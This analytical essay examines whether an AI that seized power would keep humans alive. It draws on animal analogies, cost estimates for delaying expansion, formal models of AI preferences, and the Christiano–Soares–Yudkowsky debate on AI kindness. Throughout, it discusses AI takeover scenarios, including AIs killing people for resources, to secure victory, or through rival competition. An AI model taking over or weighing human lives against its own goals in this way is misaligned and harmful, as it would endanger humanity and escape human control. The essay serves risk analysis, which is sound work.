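Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such attachments exist. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they say that some horses survived the arrival of the car because people loved horses and cared about their own horses in particular. They agree that an AI that cared about us in particular would keep us, but they think such an AI is unlikely. The example of the loved dog shows that a mind can value individuals it could improve on, which refutes any claim that powerful agents always replace what they like with something better.

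But people usually choose a dog for its breed or looks, then become attached to it by living with it. An AI that had talked to someone every day for years might become attached to them too. The training that Kirk and colleagues describe offers less opportunity for this, because the interactions are brief and isolated, and one user's approval is presumably worth as much as another's. An AI could go through a great many such interactions without having a reason to prefer a particular person.

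Attachment to individuals also does little to protect the next generation. An owner who would never replace a dog may still have it neutered, and may pick a different breed next time. An AI could similarly keep the people alive at the time of a takeover as cherished companions for the rest of their lives, while breeding or designing their successors to suit itself. Humanity in anything like its present form would then not last.

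### Dogs, aurochs and horses

Humans have had enormous power over other animals for a long time, so we can check what their liking for animals has led to.

There are probably at least 700 million dogs, compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves, but breeding has changed dogs a great deal. They are tamer than wolves, and breeders have given some of them such flat faces that they struggle to breathe. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses dogs as an example of how artificial selection can produce meek and friendly animals. Breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, and owners put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding. The example is meant to be hopeful about AIs, with humans as the breeders. If an AI were the breeder, it could use the same method on humans to turn 0.6 units of approval into 1.0.

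So dogs support the idea that a powerful species will reshape the animals it likes. But wolves still exist, and they have returned to parts of Europe and North America partly because people decided to protect them as wolves. Dogs could also spread without anyone killing wolves for being worse companions. People killed wolves mainly because wolves ate livestock. And a large share of the world's dogs are strays or village dogs that mate freely, whereas an efficient optimiser of companionship would have controlled their breeding.

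The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct. The last known one died in Poland in 1627, while cattle now number well over a billion. People wanted milk, meat and pulling power, and cattle provided them more conveniently. Farmers took over much of the aurochs' land, and hunters killed many of them. Polish kings protected the last herds, partly to keep the hunting for themselves, but the herds still shrank. In the 1920s two German zoo directors, the brothers Heinz and Lutz Heck, began crossing cattle breeds to produce animals that looked like aurochs.

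The LessWrong reader who questioned the ending of *AI 2027* found it odd that an AI would kill all the humans and later engineer imitations of them. Humans did something similar with the aurochs. The parallel is imperfect because the people who wanted the likeness lived three centuries after those who let the original die out. A single AI with a long memory and good foresight should be less prone to that kind of regret. Cattle may not be safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that several startups are trying to make beef without cows, and expect there would be many fewer cows if humanity were better at rearranging atoms.

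Horses are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when an animal stops being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after engines replaced horses, their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. In the United States, the population fell to a low of about three million around 1960 and has since recovered to six or seven million. People there now keep horses largely as a hobby, mostly for riding, showing and racing.

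This supports both sides to some extent. A fall that steep in the human population would be the worst thing that has ever happened. But the horse didn't die out, and its recovery in America had little to do with usefulness. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have never had an artificial horse that was easier and more fun to ride, cheaper to own and more loving than a real one. If they had, the decline would have been even steeper. That seems plausible, but it also means horses have never faced the kind of competitor the approval argument is about. We don't know how many riders would refuse the better horse because it wasn't real.

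How the number of horses fell also matters. A horse population can shrink by 80% in a few decades without anyone killing one, if owners stop breeding them, though in fact people did send many to slaughter. Someone who cared about every living horse could have accepted, without much guilt, a decline in which they all died of old age. Someone who valued there being a lot of horses would still have regretted it.

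Transformer's *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around, when eliminating them might better serve human aims. A reader replied in the comments that human activity has endangered more than half of primate species, and that people have not valued monkeys more than the timber and farmland they get by destroying their habitats. Monkeys therefore give little support to the idea that humans replace animals with improved versions, but they suggest that wild animals can lose their habitat to people who want the land, even if nobody wants to replace them.

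The keepers in all of these cases are human. As mammals, humans respond strongly to babies and to things that look like babies, which probably helps dogs and horses more than it would help us with an AI. Humans also can't yet build an animal from scratch, so they have had to work with the ones they found. And there are billions of humans, with very different tastes. Most Americans don't want to own a horse, but the few who do keep millions of horses alive. If many AIs with different values shared power after a takeover, a small minority that was fond of people might do the same for us. If a single AI had full control, we would need that particular AI to be fond of us.

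## What keeping humans alive would cost, and how much care would pay for it

An AI that cared about people only a little might keep them alive if that took few resources, but might not if it took many. By most estimates, it would take a tiny fraction of what an AI could eventually obtain. For some kinds of preference, almost any care would therefore be enough, but for others an AI could care about humans nearly as much as about everything else and still leave them nothing.

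### An AI that doesn't care at all

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and every other sentient creature. He argues that such an AI, though it has no wish to hurt anyone, would take Earth's plants and animals for energy if they hold more than it takes to collect them. People often ask why it wouldn't leave Earth alone and mine asteroids, and Soares replies that it would do both. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of living matter at about ten times what a day's sunlight brings to the same area. An AI could also kill people indirectly by surrounding the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze Earth.

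Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them forever. A commenter on the essay disputes this, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

Paul Christiano, replying to the same essay, thinks climate damage is a more likely cause of death. If an AI built industry as fast as it could, the waste would wreck the climate long before the AI finished a Dyson sphere. He considers the energy in living things negligible compared with the value of growing quickly.

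The physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, doubts that industry could grow that fast. He complains that extinction stories spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner. This is a fair criticism of the dates in *AI 2027*, and slower growth would give people longer to notice and resist. But if an AI already had effectively all power, slow growth would only postpone the problem, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop building when the oceans got too warm.

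Greenblatt, who is much more hopeful than Soares about human survival, accepts this default. If an AI with effectively all power did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, Greenblatt expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to have some motive to prevent this, and about how much a small motive would achieve.

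### The price of a delay

Land and food for eight billion people would take a trivial share of the resources of a civilisation that spans galaxies. The AI would lose more from delay, because avoiding killing people would make it build its industry a little more slowly and send out its first spacecraft a little later. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts this delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving Earth would take more than preserving people, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth.

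In the comments, Greenblatt describes how the less demanding kind of survival might work. The AI grows at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters. It then slows down just enough to keep the environment survivable while it rounds people up, and returns to full speed once they are inside. The oceans could then boil without killing anyone. Sparing Earth would mean doing more of the growth in space, which Greenblatt thinks would take less than three extra years and probably less than one.

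*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the figures needed to check these shares. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth now to reach, even at the speed of light. The limit is 16.5 billion light years away and shrinks by about one light year every year, measured by the galaxies' present distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of reachable volume lost each year is three times the fraction of radius lost. That is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or a little less than one part in 5 billion, which amounts to about 3 galaxies a year out of 20 billion.

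| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | What the AI might get for it, on Greenblatt's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | About 1 in a trillion | A sixtieth of one | Perhaps uploads |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | A quarter of one | People alive in shelters |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 | Probably Earth as well |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 | Almost certainly Earth as well |
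| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 15 | More time than Greenblatt thinks either would take |

Greenblatt's "less than a billionth" therefore holds by a wide margin. The upload figure looks more doubtful, because at Ord's rate a trillionth allows a delay of less than two days, and the AI would have to find and scan everyone in that time. Greenblatt says in a later comment that rounding people up for scanning would cause a delay comparable to rounding them up for shelters, so uploads may save the AI very little time.

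Christiano's range for what an AI would gain by killing humans, between a billionth and a trillionth, is also consistent with the table. He too would guess a delay of a month rather than a year, though he thinks it would be hours or days if growth were much faster, as people at Soares's institute commonly expect.

These figures assume that a month's pause at the start makes everything afterwards a month late, and that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as in the standard model of cosmology. They depend little on the speed of the AI's spacecraft. Slower craft reach fewer galaxies, but according to Ord the share lost to a delay is nearly the same for any constant speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

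Once the delay is over, the AI would give up almost nothing by being generous to humans. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach. If the AI gave humans one star permanently, it would lose at most one part in 10²¹ of the reachable stars, far less than it loses in a second of delay.

### A small share of a very large amount

A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies a civilisation could reach, which amounts to a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars. Ord thinks that for most purposes the share matters more than the absolute loss. He argues that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if it improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. He made the same point in *The precipice* (2020), arguing against a desperate rush to reach the stars. But Ord was writing about what humanity ought to do with its future, and an AI need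 not weigh its losses in the same way.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a set of Twitter posts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished in 2024, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because that sunlight is a tiny share of the sun's output. He was answering people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Seen from the sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the sun but left a hole for Earth's sunlight would give up that share of its energy. The same share of the luxury goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, about $170 billion at the time, was $77, and nobody would expect him to give a stranger $77 just because he had so much left over.

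Keeping only the people alive would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the power needed for everyone alive at 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a million billion of the sun's output, which is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about a thirtieth of a cent. Growing food in the ordinary way would take much more energy, but still a tiny share of the sun's output.

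Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but argues that whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting it, and very little on his having $170 billion. Even if Arnault spent his money on random things, he would be unlikely to buy the cookie, because he could afford fewer than three billion things at $77 each, and there are many more possible things than that.

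This is correct, and it refutes the idea that humans are safe just because keeping them alive would take a small share of an AI's resources. It leaves open what happens if the AI wants humans to live, but only slightly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that predicts humans will survive without control of their future, also treats the small share as a reason for survival only if the AI has some concern for humanity. So the two sides agree that keeping humans alive would take few resources, and that an AI with no wish to do it won't. They disagree about what an AI with a slight wish would do.

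### The same slight care under four kinds of preference

Suppose an AI slightly prefers that humans live, but keeping them alive would delay it by a month. We can consider four forms this preference could take and work out the conditions under which humans would survive in each case.

In the fixed-value case, the AI values humans being alive at *v* and everything it could obtain at *V*. If keeping humans alive means giving up a share *c* of *V*, the AI keeps them alive when *v*/*V* is greater than *c*. Here *c* is one part in 60 billion.

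An AI could value human lives more than the solar system and still not care enough to delay its expansion by a month. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, far more than it would gain from the solar system, so the commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But 8 billion units equals only 8 million stars, and Ord estimates that delay loses thousands of stars every second. Even at one thousand a second, the AI would lose 8 million stars in a little over two hours. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at between 2 and 200 stars, depending on how many stars there are, which is at least 2,000 times as much as the commenter assumed.

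If an AI places a fixed value on human survival, it kills everyone when that value is just below a threshold and keeps everyone alive when it is just above. The threshold also depends on the AI's circumstances, so if it found a way to build the shelters in half the time, it could spare people it would otherwise have killed, without any change in its values.

**Linear returns.** The AI values every extra bit of resources equally, whether the resources go to humans or to its other projects. Let *h* be the share that goes to humans, *x* the share that goes to everything else, and *w* the weight the AI gives to humans. It maximises

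(1 − *w*)*x* + *wh*, where *x* + *h* = 1.

Replacing *x* with 1 − *h* turns this into (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*h*. If *w* is less than 1/2, then 2*w* − 1 is negative and anything the AI gives to humans lowers the total, so it gives them nothing. If *w* is more than 1/2, it gives them everything. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore takes the AI from leaving no humans alive to devoting the whole reachable universe to them.

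The AI with a weight of 0.49 is about as near a miss in values as one could describe. But an AI with a weight of one billionth would have to care 500 million times as much before its care had any effect.

**Diminishing returns.** Most people value their second car less than their first. An AI might value resources in a similar way, so that each doubling of what a project has is worth the same as the last doubling. In that case it maximises

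(1 − *w*) log *x* + *w* log *h*, again with *x* + *h* = 1.

The AI will move resources from its other goals to humans until a little more would do equal good in either place, which happens when (1 − *w*)/*x* = *w*/*h*. This gives humans a share *h* equal to *w*, the weight the AI gives them. With a weight of one billionth, humans get a billionth of all resources, which is 60 times what the AI would lose from the month's delay.

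This AI gives humans resources in proportion to how much it cares about them, so any care above zero brings something. But people need a minimum to live, and an AI whose care has a weight below one part in 60 billion would offer less than the month requires.

Real preferences could easily fall between these last two cases. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources, so that a project needs four times as many resources to be worth twice as much. Humans then get a share of resources roughly equal to the square of their weight, so a weight of one billionth gives them only a billionth of a billionth. For the AI to give up the month, it would need a weight of about four in a million. If returns diminish only slightly, with value growing as the 0.9 power of resources, it would need a weight of about 8%.

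An AI with **a rule against killing** would keep people alive whether that took a trillionth of its resources or half of them. But the rule protects people only from what it counts as killing, and by default they would die as a by-product of the AI's other activities. An AI could refuse to shoot or poison anyone and still not regard warming the oceans as killing. A small change in the rule's scope could therefore decide whether everyone lives.

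| Kind of preference | What it takes for humans to survive, if the price is a month's delay | Effect of slightly more care |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | A value above one 60-billionth of all the AI could obtain | None, unless the AI is close to the line |
| Linear returns | A weight above 1/2 | None, unless the AI is close to 1/2 |
| Slightly diminishing returns (0.9 power) | A weight of about 8% | A larger share, though it starts out minute |
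| Square-root returns | A weight of about 4 in a million | A larger share |
| Logarithmic returns | A weight of about one 60-billionth | A share larger by the same proportion |
| Rule against killing | A rule that covers death as a by-product | None, because scope decides |

So how much an AI must care about humans depends on how it cares. The required weight ranges from one part in 60 billion to one half, even though keeping humans alive takes the same resources in every case.

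An AI with many drives could also mix these forms. Yudkowsky argues that if training gave an AI a messy collection of a hundred drives, more energy would probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better. Suppose that drive has linear returns, while the AI's care for humans has logarithmic ones. The AI would then give humans a fixed amount of resources, however much it had, so their share would shrink as its resources grew. Since the month's delay would lose the AI a share of everything, an amount large enough to make up for a hole in the Dyson sphere might be far too small to make up for the delay.

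### Peaches and apples

A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected to Greenblatt's estimate, calling it a fallacy to go from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated". In the reader's example, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Even someone who likes some variety may be satisfied with five favourite fruits and never buy a tenth.

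The reader thought Greenblatt had the burden of proof backwards. Greenblatt treats a small amount of care as normally enough to keep humans alive, then lists exceptions. The reader thought that a small amount of care would normally achieve nothing, and would matter only if the AI's values had some other feature, such as steeply diminishing returns or a drive for variety.

Greenblatt replied that the estimate didn't assume diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring, Greenblatt meant caring enough to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. An AI with only a slight preference, like the person in the fruit shop, might well want humans to survive, other things being equal, and still give them up for a galaxy. Greenblatt wouldn't count that as caring in this sense. Greenblatt expects a kind of caring that would persist even if the AI learned that it was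 much richer than it had thought and that the same share of its resources could buy far more of other things.

This answer clarifies what Greenblatt meant but concedes a good deal. If "slight care" means being willing to give up the resources needed to keep humans alive, then an AI with slight care would do so by definition, and the whole disagreement is about how likely an AI is to have that kind of care. Greenblatt agrees that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not spare humans, because it would not care that they were using the matter first. But people often have other kinds of motives. Greenblatt says that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

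The objector was not persuaded, and thought that care measured in shares suits humans, or "parliaments of subagents" (minds whose motives bargain with one another for influence), better than it suits a typical AI trained on rewards. But this comparison may support Greenblatt's argument more than it weakens it. In the economist John Nash's standard model of bargaining, two parties with linear preferences and bargaining powers of 1 − *w* and *w*, who get nothing if they fail to agree, would settle on the split that maximises *x*^(1 − *w*) × *h*^*w*. The logarithm of that expression is the diminishing-returns formula, so the result is again *h* = *w*. If an AI's drives bargained in this way, a weak drive to protect humans would get its small share, even if no drive on its own had diminishing returns. Training might leave an AI with drives that bargain or with one drive that always overrides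 the others, and nobody knows which is more likely.

Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to how much is at stake, and argued that a mind that was generally this insensitive would lose many of its abilities. That seems too strong, because an investor who values each doubling of wealth equally can calculate as well as any other investor, but takes fewer risks. Similarly, an AI's preferences between humans and galaxies don't have to affect how well it designs spacecraft.

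In a better version of the objection, the AI does give a share to each thing it cares about, but there may be an enormous number of such things. If it cared equally about a trillion things, including humans, humans would get a trillionth, which would cover less than two days.

The objector also asked what happens if an AI makes a choice many times over. Suppose that each time, it has a 1% chance of choosing to preserve Earth over whatever it likes better. A plan to preserve Earth might have many steps, with an opportunity to change course at each one. The chance that the AI would choose Earth ten times in a row is one in 10²⁰. An AI that made one firm commitment early on would avoid this problem, but one that kept reconsidering might sincerely say that it would like to keep humans and still never do it.

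### What could defeat care that would otherwise be enough

An AI that cares slightly about people in the right way might still not keep them alive. Greenblatt and Christiano give several reasons, most of which increase how much the AI would have to give up to do so.

An impatient AI would lose far more from the same month's delay than a patient one, which would lose only the galaxies that become unreachable in that time. An AI that discounted the future at 5% a year, like the impatient one in the approval example, would lose about 0.4% of everything it valued, some 250 million times as much as the patient one. Greenblatt adds that impatience would also make takeover less likely in most cases. If much of the value would be gone by the time a takeover was complete, the AI would have less reason to attempt one and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

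Competition could make an AI lose even more by protecting people. Two AIs might have equal amounts of industry, each doubling every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival ends the month twice its size. If both then grow at the same rate and divide the universe in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets a third of the universe instead of half. That loss of a sixth is ten billion times what it would have lost by pausing without a rival. Both AIs might want humans to live and be willing to give up a billionth of the universe for it, but whichever paused first would lose far more than that. They could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, so the danger depends on whether they can make an agreement that both trust. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

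An AI that slightly wanted to keep humans alive might also neglect that goal because it was small. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on goals that are tiny, take few resources and are unlike anything else they are doing. A company may sincerely want to preserve a rare moss on one of its building sites and still pour concrete on it. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it slightly wanted to keep humans alive and never get round to acting on it.

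The resource estimates also apply only to an AI that has already won. Before that, killing people might make its victory more likely, and a small wish to spare them probably wouldn't outweigh a significant improvement in its odds. This danger is greater with weaker AIs. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could keep humans from causing serious trouble using much less than a trillionth of its resources, whereas a weak AI might have to carry out threats, or might have no way to stop humans except by killing them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that one of them would gain from a pandemic.

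In the comments, Greenblatt gives some reasons for thinking that a takeover need not be very bloody. One is that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, but another reader replied that coup leaders want people left to rule, and an AI wouldn't need any. Greenblatt's better example is *AI 2027*, where killing large numbers of people before the AIs could do it safely would only have provoked a stronger response, and once they could, doing so made almost no difference to their hold on power.

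Finally, an AI could want something that conflicts with letting humans live. The reader who wrote about peaches and apples pointed out that if small motives count, small bad ones do too. An AI might have a slight wish to optimise Earth for economic growth, the ecosystem or beauty in a way that left no room for people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep people alive using few resources while doing something else with the planet. That would work if the AI's wish were about Earth, since people could live elsewhere, but not if it wanted to change the people themselves.

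### Rebuilding Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combined guesses about these dangers to estimate that, if AI took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25% and the share of people killed would be about 50%.

The largest component is industrial growth. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. If they do, there is a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that a small motive exists and works is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or roughly 70%. Greenblatt also gives perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. That lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid growth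 at all, which raises it a little more. This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| Active wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
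| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Adding the extinction figures gives 24%. Treating the three causes as independent gives 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people.

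These numbers depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their considered wishes, or if it pauses their uploads and never runs them again. Extinction counts only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. So if an AI stopped all births and let everyone die of old age, that would count as extinction, even if the AI never killed anybody. Greenblatt says the treatment of uploads makes little difference to the totals. Another commenter thought it could make a large difference, because a slightly kind AI might well decide that people would be happier as uploads once they had thought about it for a month, and upload them without waiting.

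John-Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on LessWrong, expects the outcomes to be closer to all or nothing. Levin argues that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin also doubts that an AI's abilities and intentions would happen to result in it killing about half of humanity. For comparison, about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share. Levin gives a 29% chance that an AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

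Levin uses these to estimate that a takeover would kill around 89% of people in expectation. The calculation seems to require treating the 63% as cases without a takeover. If the middle 8% kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths are (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. This would leave most of the gentler outcomes out of the average, so part of the gap between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may come from what each of them counts as a takeover. The argument about resistance is more substantial. Greenblatt's cost figures are for an AI that has already made itself safe from humans, and a desperate war over the climate could come before that.

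All of Greenblatt's inputs are guesses, and some of them strongly affect the result. If the chance that AIs have a small motive to keep humans alive were 50% instead of 85%, industrial growth would kill a high fraction of people more than half the time, ignoring the possibility that the AIs don't want to grow. In a later comment, Greenblatt was somewhat less optimistic, putting the chance that industrial growth kills most people at about 35%.

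The same comment separates the two motives behind the 85%. Greenblatt gives about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also gives about a 75% chance that trade with other powerful beings would give AIs enough reason to do so, provided that they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If these were independent, at least one would hold about 84% of the time, though Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated. Most of the optimism therefore comes from trade. If the AI's own care were the only protection, the original calculation would start from 35%, and the chance that the AI has a motive to keep humans alive and that this motive is strong enough would fall from about 70% to about 30%.

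## Whether an AI would care a little about humans

Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough about people to keep them alive. The fullest debate about whether such care is likely took place in 2023, in the comments on an essay by Soares. Soares argued that humans happen to have cosmopolitan values, meaning a generous concern for minds of every kind, and that an AI wouldn't acquire them just by becoming clever. Christiano accepted this, but he objected to a further idea he thought the essay conveyed, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would simply use them for their atoms.

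Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them. Soares thought the word had too many other connotations and called this pseudokindness instead. The new word is useful because an AI could fit the definition and still do terrible things to people. Christiano left aside spite and trade with other powerful beings, and asked only about tiny amounts of pseudokindness, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort for a weak species but not a big sacrifice.

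### One kind species

Humans are the only smart minds we have observed over a long period, and Christiano thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources protecting the preferences of weak agents. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would pay much more than that for all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A millionth would be about $100 million a year, and one American animal charity, the ASPCA, raises more than that. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way, a million times less than his figure for humans.

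People also spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, as a commenter pointed out in 2024. A little kindness may do nothing for the weak if other motives outweigh it, so the human example applies only when the strong give up almost nothing by sparing the weak. But an AI would be in roughly that situation after a secure takeover if a delay would lose it less than a billionth of what it could reach.

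The sample is a single species, and critics can also object that we chose the trait to fit it, like a Texas sharpshooter who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Human kindness might be the only reason we ask whether AIs will be kind. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will be kind to them or kill them, whatever the species itself is like. The objection would be fair against a prediction that AIs will like art because humans do, since we only ask about art because we like it.

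If Christiano is right about this, one observation can change our estimate a lot. To use invented numbers, suppose that either half of all intelligent species are slightly kind or only one in a thousand is, and that we begin 99% sure of the second. Any species we check is 500 times as likely to be kind in the first case. Finding that humans are kind should therefore move our odds that kindness is common from 99-to-1 against to about 5-to-1 in favour. The calculation's weakness is that it is about evolved species and an AI comes from a different process, so someone could accept it and still think that humans are a poor guide to AIs.

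### Accidents that add up

As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. Their neighbours were usually allies, they used empathy to understand one another, and religion later played a part. On this view, aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being kind, and AIs have practically none.

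Christiano found this unconvincing, because Yudkowsky had given no reason to think that these accidents produce an unusual amount of kindness, and aliens would have accidents of their own. Whether a long list of factors makes kindness rare depends on how they combine. Suppose there are ten factors, each independently present in half of all species. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will have it. If any one of them can produce a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 will have some. Christiano thinks the factors add up rather than all being necessary. This seems more likely for traces of kindness, since empathy or trading favours could plausibly produce a little kindness on its own.

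An AI has no kin and never lived in a tribe, so it might lack everything that made humans kind. Christiano replies that training gives AIs other reasons to be kind. Developers train them to do things people like and to appear kind. AIs also learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and being kind to humans is a very good strategy during training. He adds that humans had, if anything, stronger incentives to be unkind. He also doesn't think human kindness is just a crude rule that a small genome couldn't make more precise, since people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and still care a bit about all of them. He could see the arguments against AI kindness lowering the chance that an AI is slightly kind to 50% or somewhat less, but thought that a chance near zero "seems like a joke".

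Christiano also argues that having many messy preferences makes an AI more likely to care a little about humans. If an AI had a trillion separate preferences of equal weight, a single kind one would give kindness a trillionth of the total weight. If each had a one in a trillion chance of being kind, independently of the others, the AI would have a 63% chance of having at least one kind preference. But if the trillion preferences all grew out of a thousand basic ones, each with the same chance of being kind, the AI's chance would fall to one in a billion. Christiano acknowledges that the argument is stronger the less correlated the preferences are, and nobody knows how correlated an AI's would be.

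In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever ideas appear in its training text. They suspect this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. An AI that did so would also need some bias towards ideas people speak well of, or it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven.

### Whether a trace would last

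Christiano thinks the pressure against tiny amounts of kindness is so weak that arguments about what selection favours can't settle whether an AI would care a little about humans. To check this for competition between AIs, suppose two AI civilisations repeatedly double in size, but one uses a billionth of its new growth to help humans. Fewer than 200 doublings would turn a kilogram of machinery into the mass of all the stars within reach. After 200 doublings, the kinder civilisation would be about one part in ten million smaller than its rival.

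| Share of new growth spent on humans | Size after 200 doublings, compared with a rival that spends nothing |
|---|---|
| A billionth | Smaller by one part in ten million |
| 1% | About 37% of the rival's size |
| 10% | About one 30,000th of the rival's size |

So competition would have almost no effect on slight kindness but would put real generosity at a severe disadvantage. The exception is an effort that must be made all at once near the start, such as the month's pause to build shelters.

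In 2024 another commenter worried that a small amount of care for humans would be especially likely to disappear if AIs built other AIs for many generations before learning to coordinate. Greenblatt replied that an AI could care a little about humans and still do whatever it needed to stay in power, so selection wouldn't necessarily remove the care. But he agreed that in an extreme race, saving people could require more resources than an AI that cared only slightly would be able to give up.

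*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes how selection could favour AIs that care about humans. If AIs sometimes fail, and humans prefer to restore the aligned ones, alignment insures AIs against failure. But this works only while AIs need humans for repairs, and that need shrinks as they become more autonomous. Even if alignment survives, there may be too little of it to sustain the human population. After a takeover, an AI that could repair itself would gain nothing from this insurance, so any care it still had would persist mainly because it took few resources.

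Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. According to this argument, evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb, and they would eventually have become less kind if it had kept optimising them as they became smart. A person may be kind to a stranger out of a habit that formed when most of the people humans met were neighbours. Developers, however, do keep optimising AIs as they become smart. With continued training, a clever system could learn exactly when kindness is rewarded and stop being kind in other situations.

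Christiano thinks training would remove an AI's kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage on the training tasks, though he agrees that enough training on tasks where it is a serious liability would remove it. Debugging a program gives an AI little chance to be kind or unkind to anyone, so a trace of kindness might survive a lot of such training. Training that rewards an AI for deceiving or exploiting weaker parties would be far more dangerous.

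### The many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares conceded that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, those alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought there were many ways to satisfy a preference and that few of them would be good for us.

He imagined an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes, with the result that only the most careful and conscientious people stay alive and well. He also asked what such an AI would do with a baby. A baby wants milk and comfort but doesn't want to become an adult, because it doesn't know what an adult is. An AI that acted only on the baby's current preferences might keep it a baby forever.

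The supplement to If Anyone Builds It extends the list with examples for an AI that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be weirder.

| What the AI does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget | Someone wishes for the destruction of humanity |
| Separates people first, then grants their wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives |
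| Fulfils every apparent preference, including spite | The world fills with cruelty that people might have outgrown |
| Governs forever by the values of the 2020s | Wiser generations have to live by rules they have come to hate |
| Lets people change, but steers the changes | They become what the AI prefers |
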